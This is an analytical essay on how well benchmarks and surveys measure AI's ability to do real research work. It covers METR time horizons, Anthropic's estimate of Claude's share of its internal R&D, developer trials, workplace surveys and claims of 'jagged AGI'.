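Naam argues that METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons at 80% success. For matching models, these horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's internal data, which Naam takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

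The internal horizons behind these ratios work out to only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam puts the best models' benchmark horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. If Naam used the same internal figures for the ratios of 33 and 41, the benchmark estimates for matching models were a little over six hours.

OpenAI's published success rates lead to a similar answer on METR's curve, where each doubling in length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours, and the middle of the next band is twice that. In October the odds fell from 0.85 to 0.54 between them. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so the task has to be shorter than 2.8 hours by

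log(4 / 0.85) / log(0.85 / 0.54) ≈ 3.4

doublings, which makes it about 16 minutes long. The same calculation gives these results for March and October:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

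Naam also claims that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. In the table, the 80% horizon did hardly change, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled about every five months. METR's benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so by this measure the horizon for real work is growing only moderately more slowly.

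The 80% figure is also the less reliable of the two, because it is extrapolated from tasks of over two hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longest tasks in October rather than 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have risen to 36 minutes. Because the method can produce a longer horizon when agents do worse, it can't support a precise ratio. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a firmer estimate.

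Naam's article responds to three objections: the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks may be impossible, for instance because the researcher's idea doesn't work. The third could matter a lot at 80% success, because if a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them, however short they were. Leaving those tasks out would raise the October horizon in the table from 16 minutes to about 44.

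The two kinds of horizon may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may describe its own researchers, who know the code. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did on a few programming jobs, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might take METR's testers 1 to 3.6 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 would then shrink to between about 2 and 7, and much of the gap could come from familiarity with the code.

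Naam's warning still matters to employers. A manager who hears that a model has a six-hour horizon may expect it to do most of an experienced employee's daily work unaided, and OpenAI's data suggests that it would often fail. But the ratio of 33 reflects both the difficulty of real work and differences in how people choose, time and count the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities.

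### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" research?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of a company's AI research and development that AI performs. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI leads, completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises.

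In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

For the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the level of automation. The index weights tasks by human working time, so longer tasks count for more.

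The figure for Claude's share of the work is thus partly Claude's own estimate. Models often favour models from their own family when they judge quality, and they might also overrate how much those models contributed to a project. Written records may leave out help that an engineer gave in conversation. Small errors of this kind can't explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, but the exact level is uncertain.

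The 26% figure comes from a scale that measures who does most of a task. The supervisor may still reject the result or ask for changes, so even an accurate figure would not show that a quarter of Claude's work was as good as a professional's. Anthropic could also measure quality by recording how often supervisors accept Claude's work and a colleague's work without changes.

### METR's trials with developers

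Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly deciding when people can use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects that they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up study suggesting that newer models speed developers up rather than slow them down. However, METR now considers this type of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed. Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

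The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Similar caution applies to OpenAI's November survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, but the question was hypothetical, which makes that an easy answer to give.

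These trials also measure how fast a person and an AI work together, which says little about the quality of the AI's own work.

### Faster research and better work

METR has since tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

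Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Published accounts differ widely on how much AI is accelerating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

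AI can speed up a company's work without matching its professionals. If an agent proposes 20 changes overnight and 19 are useless, a researcher who quickly spots the good one may still get more done. The benefit can be smaller, though. METR's Kwa has a model that estimates research speed from Anthropic's code output, and a commenter on it reports that their team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones only about as often. METR's 1.9 figure also refers to progress on well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about judgment.

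### What happens to work that nobody corrects?

Colleagues who receive AI's work are better placed to judge it than the people who delegated it. Some call this work "workslop" when it looks polished but lacks the accuracy, context or substance to be useful. In a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees reported by Fortune (2025), 40% had received workslop in the past month. Recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece.

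That survey predates the current models, and it doesn't measure how often AI's work is bad. Someone who received 50 good AI-written documents and a single useless one would count among the 40%. The employees also had to guess which work came from AI, and may have blamed AI for some bad writing that their colleagues did themselves.

Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* describes a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, of more than 1,100 US users of AI. Only 2% said they typically don't need to revise AI's output, and 58% spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing it. Yet only 1% thought AI made them less productive. If these impressions are right, AI can be worth using even when its first drafts are below a professional's standard.

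An employer could test unedited work directly with a blind trial on randomly drawn assignments. Managers would decide whether to use each first attempt as it is, without knowing whether an agent or an employee produced it. The employer would have to keep the work from clients until the trial was over, since an undetected mistake could do harm.

### Is Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI"?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies AI at work, described Claude Fable 5.2 in November as almost AGI, or "jagged AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and "jagged" means that its abilities are very uneven. According to Mowshowitz, Mollick's requests included launching a business that makes money, carrying out original academic research, hacking a piece of hardware and recreating the hardest humanities course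 in history.

These requests are much vaguer than most benchmark tasks and left the model to determine what a good result would be. Even one success is strong evidence that the model can do such work. But Mollick is an unusually skilled user who chose the tasks, and a few demonstrations can't show how often the model would fail. Nobody gave the same requests to a professional for comparison.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the more sceptical view in its title with a test based on two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors wrote down their main research questions, and agents tried to answer them with thousands of dollars' worth of computing to spend. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers were unpublished, and people had already worked on the same questions.

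Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because researchers rarely write papers about failed projects. An agent that failed on these two questions might have succeeded on others that the researchers had abandoned.

Mollick's examples and this test are compatible, since a model with uneven abilities could start a business and still be a poor researcher. The disagreement is partly about whether to call such a model "general". For someone deciding what to delegate, the unevenness matters more than the name. Mowshowitz, for example, uses Fable 5.2 for difficult tasks but prefers the cheaper Opus 5.5 for editing because it edits better.
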